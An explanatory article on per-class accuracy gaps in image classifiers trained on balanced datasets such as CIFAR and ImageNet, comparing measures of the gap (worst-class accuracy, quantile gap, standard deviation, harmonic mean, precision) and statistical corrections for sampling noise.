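# Worst-class accuracy and unequal performance across classes in image classifiers trained on balanced data

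## Unequal accuracy in classifiers trained on balanced data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, or class, from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ostrich". Developers usually grade a classifier by its overall accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly, but accuracy can vary widely between classes. Worst-class accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any single class. It can be very low even when the training data are balanced, meaning that every class has the same or nearly the same number of pictures. On ImageNet, the field's standard large dataset, one widely used network correctly labels every test picture of an ostrich but fewer than one in six test pictures of a screen.

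Differences in accuracy between classes matter most when one class is more important than the others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where a model with high average accuracy is dangerous if its accuracy is low on the "human" class.

### From picture to label

A present-day classifier is a neural network with two parts. The first, by far the larger, consists of many layers that turn the pixels of a picture into features, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The second is the final layer, which holds one weight vector per class. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, write the score of class *k* for a picture *x* as

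$$z_k = \mathbf{w}_k^\top \phi(x)$$

where φ(*x*) stands for the features and **w**ₖ for the weight vector of the class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A wrong answer can therefore come from features that fail to separate two kinds of picture, or from weight vectors that put the border between them in the wrong place.

Training usually sets both parts at once. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1,

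$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the cross-entropy loss for one picture is −ln *p* of the correct class. Suppose the scores for a picture are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The probabilities are then about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the picture does show a cat, the loss is 0.35; if it shows a dog, the loss is 1.35. Each training step adjusts the weights so as to raise the score of the correct class and lower the scores of the others, and it pushes hardest against the wrong classes that had received the most probability.

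Training minimises the average loss over all the training pictures. With balanced data, every class supplies the same number of terms to that average, but this does not ensure similar accuracy across classes because the average does not penalise differences between them. A network that is nearly perfect on ostriches and poor on screens can have the same average loss as a network that makes errors equally often on both.

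### The confusion matrix

Researchers check where a classifier goes wrong by running it on pictures that were not in its training data and counting its answers in a confusion matrix, which has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. The numbers below are an invented example with three classes and 100 test pictures per class.

| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "truck" |
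|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| dog | 18 | 80 | 2 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 98 |

The diagonal shows the correct answers, 248 out of 300 pictures, for an overall accuracy of 82.7%. Per-class accuracy, or recall, is the share of a class's test pictures that the model labels correctly. Calculated from each class's row, it is 70% for cats, 80% for dogs and 98% for trucks. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of these, 70%. A class gap is a difference between one model's accuracies on two classes, such as the 28 points between trucks and cats. Because the three classes have equally many test pictures, overall accuracy is the mean of the three recalls, so high recall on trucks offsets low recall on cats.

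Precision, calculated from a column of the confusion matrix, is the share of pictures given a label that really belong to that class. This classifier labelled 89 pictures "cat" and was right about 70 of them, a precision of 79%. For "dog" it was right about 80 out of 109, or 73%, and its precision for "truck" was 96%. "Cat" therefore has the lowest recall and "dog" the lowest precision, both because the classifier tends to choose "dog" in doubtful cases. An auditor who looked only at recall would see the problem with cats but miss the low precision for "dog".

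A confusion matrix counts disagreements between the classifier and the label, and sometimes the label is wrong. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, on ImageNet's training pictures for three cat classes. It agreed with the label on 99.2% of the "tiger" pictures but only 6.9% of the "tiger cat" pictures. It classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" pictures as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues believe that about that share do show tigers.

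### Three datasets

Most of the evidence on class gaps comes from three public datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures per class | Test pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 (smallest class: 732) | 50 |

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew the two CIFAR sets from a larger collection of tiny photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "truck" covers only big trucks, and that neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has finer classes, in 20 groups of five. One group is maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, and another is baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Within each set, every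 class has the same number of images.

The 1,000-class version of ImageNet has kept the same classes since 2012, when it was used in an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's makers collected candidate pictures for each class from image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the object. The classes are varied and include "restaurant", "velvet" and 120 breeds of dog. The organisers did not release the labels of the 100,000 official test pictures, so researchers normally test on the 50,000 validation pictures, as Kisel and colleagues note.

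ImageNet is only nearly balanced. According to the ImageNet website, it has 1,281,167 training pictures, with 732 to 1,300 per class. Almost all classes have exactly 1,300, according to *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021). *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) counts 104 classes with fewer training pictures than the rest. If the other 896 classes all have 1,300, those 104 average about 1,120, or 14% fewer.

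### The gap on balanced data

In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network often used as a reference model, on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on each class. Overall accuracy was 77.8%, but it ranged from 100% for the best class, "ostrich", to 16% for the worst, "screen". Each class has 50 test images, so the model classified every ostrich image correctly but only 8 of the screen images.

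Stronger networks improved worst-class accuracy little. ResNet-101, with about twice as many layers as ResNet-50, reached 79.4% overall and the same 16% as ResNet-50 on its worst class. ViT-B, a vision transformer (a newer design that treats a picture as a sequence of patches), reached 83.6% overall and 20% on its worst class. Its overall accuracy was 5.8 points higher than ResNet-50's, but it classified only two more pictures correctly in its worst class than ResNet-50 did in its own.

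Accuracy also differs widely between classes when class sizes are exactly equal, so ImageNet's mild imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 that Cui and colleagues trained had 98% accuracy on its best class and 51% on its worst. On Food-101, which has 750 training and 250 test pictures of each dish, the range was 98.4% to 55.2%. The range was wider on FGVC Aircraft, from 91.2% to 9.0%, but that dataset has only 100 pictures of each aircraft model, split between training, validation and testing. Results from so few pictures are unreliable, so the CIFAR-100 and Food-101 figures are better evidence.

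The 16% figure for "screen" probably makes the network look worse at recognising screens than it is. ImageNet also has a class "monitor", and Kirichenko and colleagues list the two among pairs of classes that are practically indistinguishable. A classifier that answers "monitor" for a picture labelled "screen" is marked wrong, though hardly anyone would call that a mistake.

### How the subject arose

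Researchers knew early on that some classes were harder than others. Russakovsky and colleagues recorded the best accuracy that any entry to the ImageNet competition from 2012 to 2014 had reached on each class. Even by this generous measure, accuracy ranged from 100%, for 121 classes, down to 59%, with "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant" among the hardest. These figures are not comparable with the 16% for "screen", because entrants submitted a list of labels for each picture and the best match counted. Russakovsky and colleagues treated the spread as a guide to where research should go next. They tested, for instance, whether classes did badly because the objects were small in the picture, and found only a very weak correlation of 0.14 between accuracy and the share of the picture that the object fills.

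Most other work attributed unequal accuracy to unequal class sizes, understandably, since their effect is large and easy to reproduce. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still introduces the confusion matrix with an example in which a small network trains on 400 pictures each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks. The network classifies 50.3% of the test pictures correctly and spreads its answers for the trucks across the other three classes. Cui and colleagues observe that most research on imbalanced data has also concentrated on class frequency.

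From 2020 on, researchers studied accuracy gaps between classes that class size could explain little or none of. Benz and colleagues mainly studied adversarial training (a defence against deliberately doctored images), but they also found gaps in ordinarily trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer ResNet labelled 92.9% of all test pictures correctly but only 83.7% of the cats. They also compared networks of different designs by how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average. These patterns were similar across networks, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns) above 0.93 for every pair on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or learning-rate schedule made little difference. Benz and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from the data rather than from any particular network, and conjectured that "cat" and "dog" do worst on CIFAR-10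 because they resemble each other. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that training on altered copies of the pictures can raise average accuracy while cutting the accuracy of individual ImageNet classes by as much as 20%.

Benz and colleagues used the word "fairness" for equal accuracy across classes before Cui and colleagues made it the centre of their study. Cui and colleagues defined unfairness as the disparity in accuracy between classes and presented it as a general problem of image classification. Whether the word fits is debatable. Zhu and colleagues, who repeat the 100% and 16% figures, write mostly of "performance disparity" and give reliable deployment as the reason to care about it. Their paper adds no independent support for the figures, since three of them also co-wrote *Classes Are Not Equal*.

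### Long-tailed data and demographic groups

Two better-known problems are easy to mistake for this one. The first is long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many pictures and most have few. Networks then do badly on the rare classes. The usual remedies rely on differences in class frequency, so they have nothing to correct in balanced data. Logit adjustment, for example, builds into the loss a margin proportional to ln(P(*y*′)/P(*y*)), where P(*y*) is the frequency of the correct class and P(*y*′) that of a competing one. When the frequencies are equal, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

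Fairness research usually studies accuracy gaps between demographic groups and, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, typically deals with sensitive attributes such as gender and race. These groups are normally not among the answers a system can give, whereas classes are, and a class such as "screen" does not describe people at all. The two kinds of gap can still coincide. In CIFAR-100, "man" and "woman" are classes, so a difference in accuracy between them is also a difference between groups of people.

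## Choosing a measure of the gap between classes

An auditor with a full list of per-class accuracies still needs a few numbers that describe how unequal they are. Overall accuracy is not one of them, because on a test set with equally many pictures per class it is just the mean recall. With *K* classes, and *r*꜀ for the recall of class *c*,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} r_c$$

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class recalls, so it does not measure the gap between classes. A mean of 78% can come from a network with 78% recall on every class or from one with 100% on half the classes and 56% on the rest. Balanced accuracy differs from overall accuracy only when classes have different numbers of test images. With 900 cats and 100 trucks, and recalls of 70% and 98%, overall accuracy is 72.8% and balanced accuracy is 84%. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets and the ImageNet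 validation set have the same number of images in every class, so the two measures are equal on them.

### Ten recalls to work with

Zhu and colleagues list the recall of every CIFAR-10 class for two networks, one trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and one with MR², their own method, which requires a larger safety margin for hard classes. They do not name the architecture behind these figures. They used only 10% of the training set, or 5,000 pictures, because networks trained on all of it do so well that recall varies little between classes. The gaps are therefore wider than they would be with the full training set, so the figures are convenient for arithmetic but a poor guide to CIFAR-10 in general.

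| Class | Ordinary training (%) | MR² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| truck | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| ship | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| frog | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| horse | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| airplane | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| deer | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| dog | 70.5 | 77.3 |
| bird | 70.1 | 78.3 |
| cat | 62.5 | 71.6 |

The mean for ordinary training is 77.9%. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use that column.

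### Measures built on the best and worst classes

In symbols, worst-class accuracy is

$$r_{\min} = \min_c r_c$$

Worst-class accuracy here is 62.5%, for cats. The network labels at least this share of the test pictures in every class correctly. But the measure depends only on the lowest class, so it would not change if the recalls for dogs and birds both fell to 63%. Chance can also easily lower it, because it is the minimum of many noisy numbers.

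Worst-class accuracy also cannot distinguish between models that each have a class at 0%. Cui and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, on ImageNet. Both had a worst-class accuracy of 0%, although the larger version averaged 40.3% on the hard third of classes and the smaller one 33.4%.

The maximum gap is the distance between the extremes:

$$\Delta_{m} = \max_c r_c - \min_c r_c$$

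The maximum gap, which is the best class's accuracy minus the worst class's, is 91.4 − 62.5 = 28.9 points in the example. On ImageNet it adds almost no information beyond worst-class accuracy, because the best class is usually at 100% and the gap is then 100 minus worst-class accuracy.

Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, soften the dependence on single classes with a quantile gap, the mean of the *k* best recalls minus the mean of the *k* worst. If *T* is the set of the *k* classes with the highest recall and *L* the set of the *k* classes with the lowest,

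$$\Delta_{q} = \frac{\sum_{c\in T} r_c - \sum_{c\in L} r_c}{k}$$

They set *k* to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. For the ten recalls above and *k* = 2, the two best classes average 89.25% and the two worst average 66.3%, so the quantile gap is 22.95 points. The quantile gap depends on *k* and equals the maximum gap when *k* = 1, so anyone who reports it has to state *k*.

### The easy-minus-hard gap

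The quantile gap picks its best and worst classes afresh for each network. The easy-minus-hard gap fixes them in advance:

$$\Delta_{eh} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{c\in E} r_c - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H} r_c$$

where *E* is the set of easy classes and *H* the set of hard ones. Cui and colleagues take the top and bottom thirds of a reference model's per-class accuracies. Pukowski and Osmani sort the classes by a hardness estimate from training instead, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

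Ten classes can be split roughly into thirds, as three easy, four intermediate and three hard. The easy classes (automobile, truck and ship) average 88.0% accuracy and the hard classes (dog, bird and cat) average 67.7%, a gap of 20.3 points. Because the classes were ranked by this network's own accuracies, the gap equals its quantile gap for *k* = 3 and is the largest that any choice of three easy and three hard classes could give for this network. If a second network's worst class is not among these six, its easy-minus-hard gap will miss that class.

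With fixed groups, a comparison between models follows the same classes, which can change the conclusion. On ImageNet, Cui and colleagues found that average accuracy on the hard third of classes rose from 59.4% with ResNet-50 to 68.9% with the vision transformer ViT-B, and the gap between the easy and hard thirds shrank from 33.7 to 26.5 points. Worst-class accuracy barely rose between the same two models, so by that measure alone, better networks would seem to do little for hard classes. Some of the shrinkage in the gap may come from the method, since ResNet-50 was also the reference model used to define the thirds.

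Averaging accuracy over many classes can hide a severe drop in one of them. A third of ImageNet is about 333 classes, so if accuracy on one hard class fell from 60% to zero, the average for its third would drop by only 0.18 points.

### Measures of spread

The standard deviation uses every class:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}(r_c - \bar r)^2}$$

where *r̄* is the mean recall. For the ten recalls it is 8.3 points. (Some software divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K*, which gives 8.8.) Squaring gives distant classes the most influence: cats alone account for 34% of the sum of squares. Automobiles account for another 26%, because the standard deviation counts an unusually good class as a departure from equality just as it does an unusually bad one.

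Pukowski and Osmani also use the median absolute deviation, which is much less sensitive to outliers:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_c\,\bigl|\,r_c - \text{median}(r)\,\bigr|$$

The median recall is 77.75%, and the median absolute deviation from it is 7.45 points. If the network stopped recognising cats altogether, the median absolute deviation would stay the same, while the standard deviation would triple to 24.8. Statisticians value this robustness when an outlier may be a data error, but in an audit of classes, the outlier is often what the auditor is looking for. The median absolute deviation is more useful alongside the other measures, because if it falls with them, a change has affected the middle of the range and not only the extremes.

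The largest comparison of models by spread comes from Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. One of these is "class balance", which combines the standard deviation of the class accuracies with the standard deviation of the network's average confidence on each class:

$$B = \sqrt{(1-\sigma_{\text{accuracy}})\,(1-\sigma_{\text{confidence}})}$$

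Both standard deviations are fractions, so a perfectly even network scores 1. Hesse and colleagues offer the score as a simplified stand-in for fairness, since no standard measure exists. The score makes differences between networks look small. In the CIFAR-10 example, its accuracy term would be 0.917 for ordinary training and 0.941 for MR². Another drawback is that a network that is equally confident on every class does well on the confidence term, whether or not its confidence is justified.

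Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, have high class balance on ImageNet. But the two CLIP models in Cui and colleagues' study had 0% accuracy on their worst classes and easy-minus-hard gaps of 50.9 and 43.3 points. The different measures and the choice of models could each explain part of this conflict. It is not safe to describe vision-language models as balanced without naming the measure.

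### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of the recalls is

$$\text{HM} = \frac{K}{\sum_c 1/r_c}$$

Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, proposed evaluating networks trained on long-tailed data by the harmonic mean of the per-class recalls and by the lowest recall, because they argued that all categories matter equally in real applications. Researchers in that field usually group the classes by number of training pictures and report an average for each group. Du and Wu objected that such an average can hide a class with very low recall, and that the classes with the fewest training pictures do not always have the lowest recall.

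The evidence came from a version of CIFAR-100 reduced to 10,847 training images, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The test set stayed balanced. Across five published methods, mean accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 51.2%, but recall on the worst class was between 2% and 5% for all of them.

Du and Wu illustrate the appeal of the harmonic mean with two class recalls, 0.01 and 0.99. Their ordinary mean is 0.5, which looks acceptable, but their harmonic mean is 0.02. Raising a recall that is already high barely changes the harmonic mean, so a method has to improve its weak classes to score well.

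The case for the harmonic mean is weaker on balanced data, because recalls are seldom near zero. The harmonic mean of the ten CIFAR-10 recalls is 77.0%, only 0.9 points below the ordinary mean, even though the largest gap between two classes is 28.9 points. When recalls are fairly close together, the difference between the two means is roughly the variance divided by the mean, which here is 69.0 / 77.9 ≈ 0.9. The next table lowers the recall for cats and keeps the other nine fixed.

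| Recall for cats (%) | Mean recall (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5 | 77.9 | 77.0 |
| 30 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
| 10 | 72.7 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 71.8 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 71.7 | 0 |

With more classes, the accuracy of a single class must fall even lower before the harmonic mean drops noticeably. In a hypothetical 1,000-class network with 77.8% accuracy on 999 classes and 16% on the last, the harmonic mean would be 77.5%.

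The harmonic mean has the opposite problem when a class has no correct answers, because that one class makes the mean zero, however accurate the others are. Every existing method Du and Wu tested on a long-tailed version of ImageNet had at least one such class, so they replaced the zeros with 0.001 to get usable numbers. The result then depends largely on the replacement value. If cats were at zero in the example above, a replacement of 0.001 (0.1%) would give a harmonic mean of 1.0%, and 0.01 would give 9.0%.

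### How much did the gap shrink?

All the measures show an improvement with MR² when applied to both CIFAR-10 networks, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The easy and hard classes are the ones that are easy and hard for the network with ordinary training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | MR² | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall (%) | 77.9 | 81.9 | – |
| Worst-class accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 71.6 | – |
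| Harmonic mean (%) | 77.0 | 81.5 | – |
| Maximum gap (points) | 28.9 | 20.5 | −29% |
| Quantile gap, *k* = 2 (points) | 22.95 | 16.1 | −30% |
| Easy-minus-hard gap (points) | 20.3 | 13.8 | −32% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 8.3 | 5.9 | −30% |
| Median absolute deviation (points) | 7.45 | 3.05 | −59% |

The gap shrinks by about 30% on four measures and by 59% on the median absolute deviation, so a paper that reported only the last could truthfully claim to have more than halved it. With ten classes, the median absolute deviation is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median. For both networks, those distances belong to dogs and birds, two classes that MR² happened to help a great deal.

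### Two networks, opposite rankings

Sometimes the measures disagree even about which network is more equal. Take two invented networks and six classes.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls (%) | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 60 | 95, 95, 95, 75, 75, 75 |
| Mean recall (%) | 85 | 85 |
| Worst-class accuracy (%) | 60 | 75 |
| Maximum gap (points) | 30 | 20 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 11.2 | 10.0 |
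| Harmonic mean (%) | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Quantile gap, *k* = 2 (points) | 15 | 20 |
| Median absolute deviation (points) | 0 | 10 |

Network B scores better on worst-class accuracy, the maximum gap, the standard deviation and the harmonic mean. Network A scores better on the quantile gap and the median absolute deviation, and its classes count as perfectly equal on the second of these. Both rankings are reasonable. A has one bad class, which its owner could perhaps send to a human for checking, while B is mediocre on half of its inputs.

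The CIFAR-100 results of Cui and colleagues show a milder reversal. The easy-minus-hard gap was 21.3 points for ResNet-50 and 22.1 for WideResNet-34-10, so ResNet-50 looks slightly more equal. But ResNet-50's worst class had 51% accuracy, against 57% for WideResNet's. The 0.8-point difference in the gap deserves little weight, because the classes were grouped into thirds by WideResNet's accuracy, which makes WideResNet's gap as large as any such grouping could.

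The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. In Du and Wu's results on the thinned CIFAR-100, the method MiSLAS had a higher mean accuracy than the method LADE (47.1% to 44.4%) but a lower harmonic mean (30.9% to 32.6%). The two tied on lowest recall, at 5%.

### Precision, for people who rely on the label

Every measure so far is built on recall. Someone who sees only the output cares more about precision, which has a simple relation to recall. If a class has *n* test pictures and the network gives its label *m* times, then

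$$\text{precision} = \text{recall}\times\frac{n}{m}$$

Precision and recall for a class are equal when the network predicts that class exactly as often as it occurs. If the network predicts it more often, precision falls below recall.

Pukowski and Osmani compared recall and precision across classes, using recall averaged over five ResNet-18 networks, and found a correlation of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. When the networks often miss a class, their predictions of that class are therefore usually also often wrong. For example, a network that misses many cats may also be unreliable when it labels an image "cat".

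On imbalanced data, a classifier can miss most images of a class and still be reliable when it predicts that class. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a network trained on few pictures of trucks misses most trucks but is usually right when it answers "truck", because it rarely gives that answer. Advice drawn from imbalanced data, such as trusting a label the classifier rarely gives, may fail for a classifier trained on balanced data.

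A correlation of 0.94 still leaves room for exceptions, and the class with the lowest recall need not have the lowest precision. Worst-class precision covers this case:

$$p_{\min} = \min_c \frac{\text{correct answers }c}{\text{all answers }c}$$

It has no value for a label that the network never gives, so an auditor should list such labels separately.

Reducing the recall gap does not have to widen the precision gap, although Pukowski and Osmani conclude from the correlation that it must. Making a network predict "cat" more often raises recall for cats but lowers precision, and their resampling method had this effect. But a network that learned to tell cats from dogs better could improve both.

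Precision also depends on how common each class is where the classifier is used, whereas a balanced test set makes all classes equally common. In the earlier invented confusion matrix for cats, dogs and trucks, the precision of "cat" was 79%. If the test set had 1,000 dogs instead of 100, and the same share of them were labelled "cat", precision would fall to 28% (70 of the 251 images labelled "cat"), while recall would stay the same.

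### Grouping similar classes

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* that a classifier that is accurate overall may still fail badly on particular classes or subtasks, and that a single number cannot show this even for a fixed test set. They propose a range of worst-case measures that need no new data. Some extend to superclasses, which are groups of related classes, and can reveal that a model is exceptionally bad at one whole group.

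A simple worst-superclass measure averages the recalls within each superclass and takes the lowest average. In the CIFAR-10 example with ordinary training, the four vehicle classes average 85.1% and the six animal classes 73.1%, so the worst-superclass figure is 73.1%. Animals have lower recall as a group, though frogs and horses both have higher recall than airplanes.

Another version counts any answer from the right superclass as correct. In the invented confusion matrix, accuracy is 28 points lower on cats than on trucks when the exact class is required. If cats and dogs form one superclass, accuracy is 98% on all three classes. The appropriate count depends on how much the confusion matters in the application. Mistaking a cat for a dog may not matter in a driver-assistance system, but it would in a vet's filing system.

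### What to report together

A gap measure should always be reported with a measure of accuracy, because a gap can shrink when a network gets worse on its better classes. If every recall above 70% in the CIFAR-10 example fell to exactly 70%, the maximum gap would shrink from 28.9 to 7.5 points, although no class had improved. Reporting overall and worst-class accuracy would make this clear, since overall accuracy would fall to 69.3% and worst-class accuracy would stay at 62.5%.

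A sound minimum report therefore includes overall accuracy, worst-class accuracy with the name of the class, a quantile gap with its *k*, and worst-class precision with the name of the label. The quantile gap is needed because worst-class accuracy depends on a single class, and worst-class precision is needed because people act on predicted labels. An auditor comparing several models can add the easy-minus-hard gap, using the same reference model for all of them, preferably one outside the comparison. The harmonic mean is worth adding only when some recalls are close to zero.

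Auditors should report the recall and precision of every class alongside these figures. The list is ten lines long for CIFAR-10 and a small file for ImageNet, and readers can use it to calculate any measure the auditor left out.

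## Telling a real gap from chance

Every measure of the gap is computed from per-class accuracies, each estimated from a limited number of test images. Another draw of images would give somewhat different figures, and so would a second training run. The gaps on ImageNet are far too large to be due to chance alone, but chance does inflate them, and it can make a useless method appear to help the hard classes.

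### The precision of one class's accuracy

If a network's true accuracy on a class is *r*, and the *n* test images are a random sample of that class, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 78%, that is 5.9 points with ImageNet's 50 images per class and 1.3 points with CIFAR-10's 1,000. The textbook 95% interval, the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples and extreme values. For a class with 50 correct answers out of 50 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this:

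$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *r̂* is the measured accuracy and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Applied to some of the accuracies from earlier sections, it gives:

| Class | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet "screen", ResNet-50 | 8 of 50 | 16 | 8.3–28.5 |
| ImageNet worst class, ViT-B | 10 of 50 | 20 | 11.2–33.0 |
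| ImageNet "ostrich", ResNet-50 | 50 of 50 | 100 | 92.9–100 |
| CIFAR-100 worst class, ResNet-50 | 51 of 100 | 51 | 41.3–60.6 |
| CIFAR-10 "cat", 56-layer ResNet | 837 of 1,000 | 83.7 | 81.3–85.9 |

The intervals for the worst classes of ResNet-50 and ViT-B overlap almost entirely, so the difference between 16% and 20% is no evidence that either network is better on its worst class.

A Wilson interval is valid for a class that the auditor picked before seeing the results, but "screen" is in the table because it came last out of 1,000. The Bonferroni correction, a simple way to allow for this, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of classes. The interval for "screen" then runs from about 4% to 45%, which is very wide but still far below the network's overall accuracy of 77.8%.

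### The worst of many equal classes

If a network had a true accuracy of 78% on every ImageNet class, its measured accuracies would still differ, because each class has only 50 test images and some classes would draw harder images than others. Under the binomial distribution, the expected accuracy is 57.6% for the worst of the 1,000 classes and 94.6% for the best. The maximum gap would be about 37 points, even though all the classes were equally hard. If the classes were sorted into thirds by these same measured accuracies, the top third would average about 13 points higher than the bottom third, also by chance.

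The gap that chance alone produces depends on the number of classes and even more on the number of images per class. In the next table, every class has a true accuracy of 78%.

| Test set | Standard error for one class (points) | Expected worst class (%) | Expected easy-minus-hard gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 76 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 67 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 5.9 | 58 | 13 |

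The gaps observed on ImageNet are much larger than these chance gaps. ResNet-50's worst class has 16% accuracy, compared with the 58% expected from chance alone. If a network's true accuracy were 78% on every class, the probability of any class scoring as low as 16% would be less than one in a million billion. ResNet-50's gap between easy and hard classes is 33.7 points.

### Subtracting the noise

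Independent sources of variation add as variances, not as standard deviations, so noise adds much less to a large gap than it would create by itself. Subtracting 13 from 33.7 would therefore underestimate the real gap.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out the correction for groups of people, and it applies equally to classes. The expected variance of the measured accuracies is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. An auditor can therefore estimate the true variance as

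$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_c (\hat r_c-\bar r)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{\hat r_c(1-\hat r_c)}{n_c}$$

and set it to zero if the result is negative.

The published averages are enough for a rough estimate of the real gap for ResNet-50. In a bell-shaped distribution, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.18 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 33.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 15.4 and a variance of about 239. Subtracting the average squared standard error, about 30, leaves a true variance of about 209 and a standard deviation of about 14.5 points. The gap between the truly easiest and hardest thirds is therefore about 31.5 points. These figures are approximate because real class accuracies are skewed, but chance accounts for only a small part of the gap.

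The correction matters more when the groups are small or the true differences are slight. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six measures they tried, including the maximum gap and the variance, were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. Because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many test images per class as CIFAR-10, uncorrected figures for the two are not comparable.

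Bootstrapping, the usual way to put an interval around such a measure, makes the problem worse. It draws new samples from the observed data with replacement and recalculates the measure each time, which adds a second layer of sampling noise to the first. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, much like a small ImageNet. Not one of 1,000 bootstrap intervals at the 95% level contained the true variance, zero, whether or not they applied the simple correction inside each resample. The intervals worked once they subtracted both layers of noise, replacing each squared standard error with

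$$\frac{2\,r^*_c(1-r^*_c)}{n_c}-\frac{r^*_c(1-r^*_c)}{n_c^2}$$

where *r\** is the accuracy in the resample. Coverage was then 99.7%. When the true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, coverage was 15.4% without correction, 67.6% with the simple one and 94.9% with the double one.

### Regression to the mean

A class can land in the hard third because it is hard, because its 50 test images happened to be harder than usual for that class, or both. Chance is unlikely to produce such hard images for all of these classes again, so the hard third as a whole will score higher on a second test with new images even if the network stays the same, an effect called regression to the mean.

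For ResNet-50, noise makes up about an eighth of the variance between classes (30 of 239). On fresh images, the hard third's accuracy would therefore rise by roughly an eighth of its distance from the average, or 2.3 points, and the gap between the same easy and hard thirds would shrink from 33.7 to about 29.5 points. When classes are ranked by an old network's accuracy and then used to test a new one, some of this shrinkage looks like an improvement in the new network.

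The amount of regression to the mean depends on whether the two networks fail on the same images. There is none if both are tested on the same 50 pictures of a class and miss exactly the same ones, while the full effect appears if their errors within each class are unrelated. Networks usually share many errors, so the effect is usually partial. Because Cui and colleagues ranked the classes by ResNet-50's accuracy, up to about 4 of the 7.2 points by which the gap shrank from ResNet-50 to ViT-B could be regression to the mean.

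Zhu and colleagues also divide the classes into thirds. They cite Cui and colleagues for the metric and mention a "per-class accuracy ranking", but do not say which network it comes from or whether it uses separate images. On ImageNet, their method MR² raised accuracy on the hard third from 56.4% to 59.6%, but on the easy third by only 0.4 points. If the ranking came from the ordinarily trained network and the networks' errors were unrelated, regression to the mean alone would raise accuracy on the hard third by more than 2 points.

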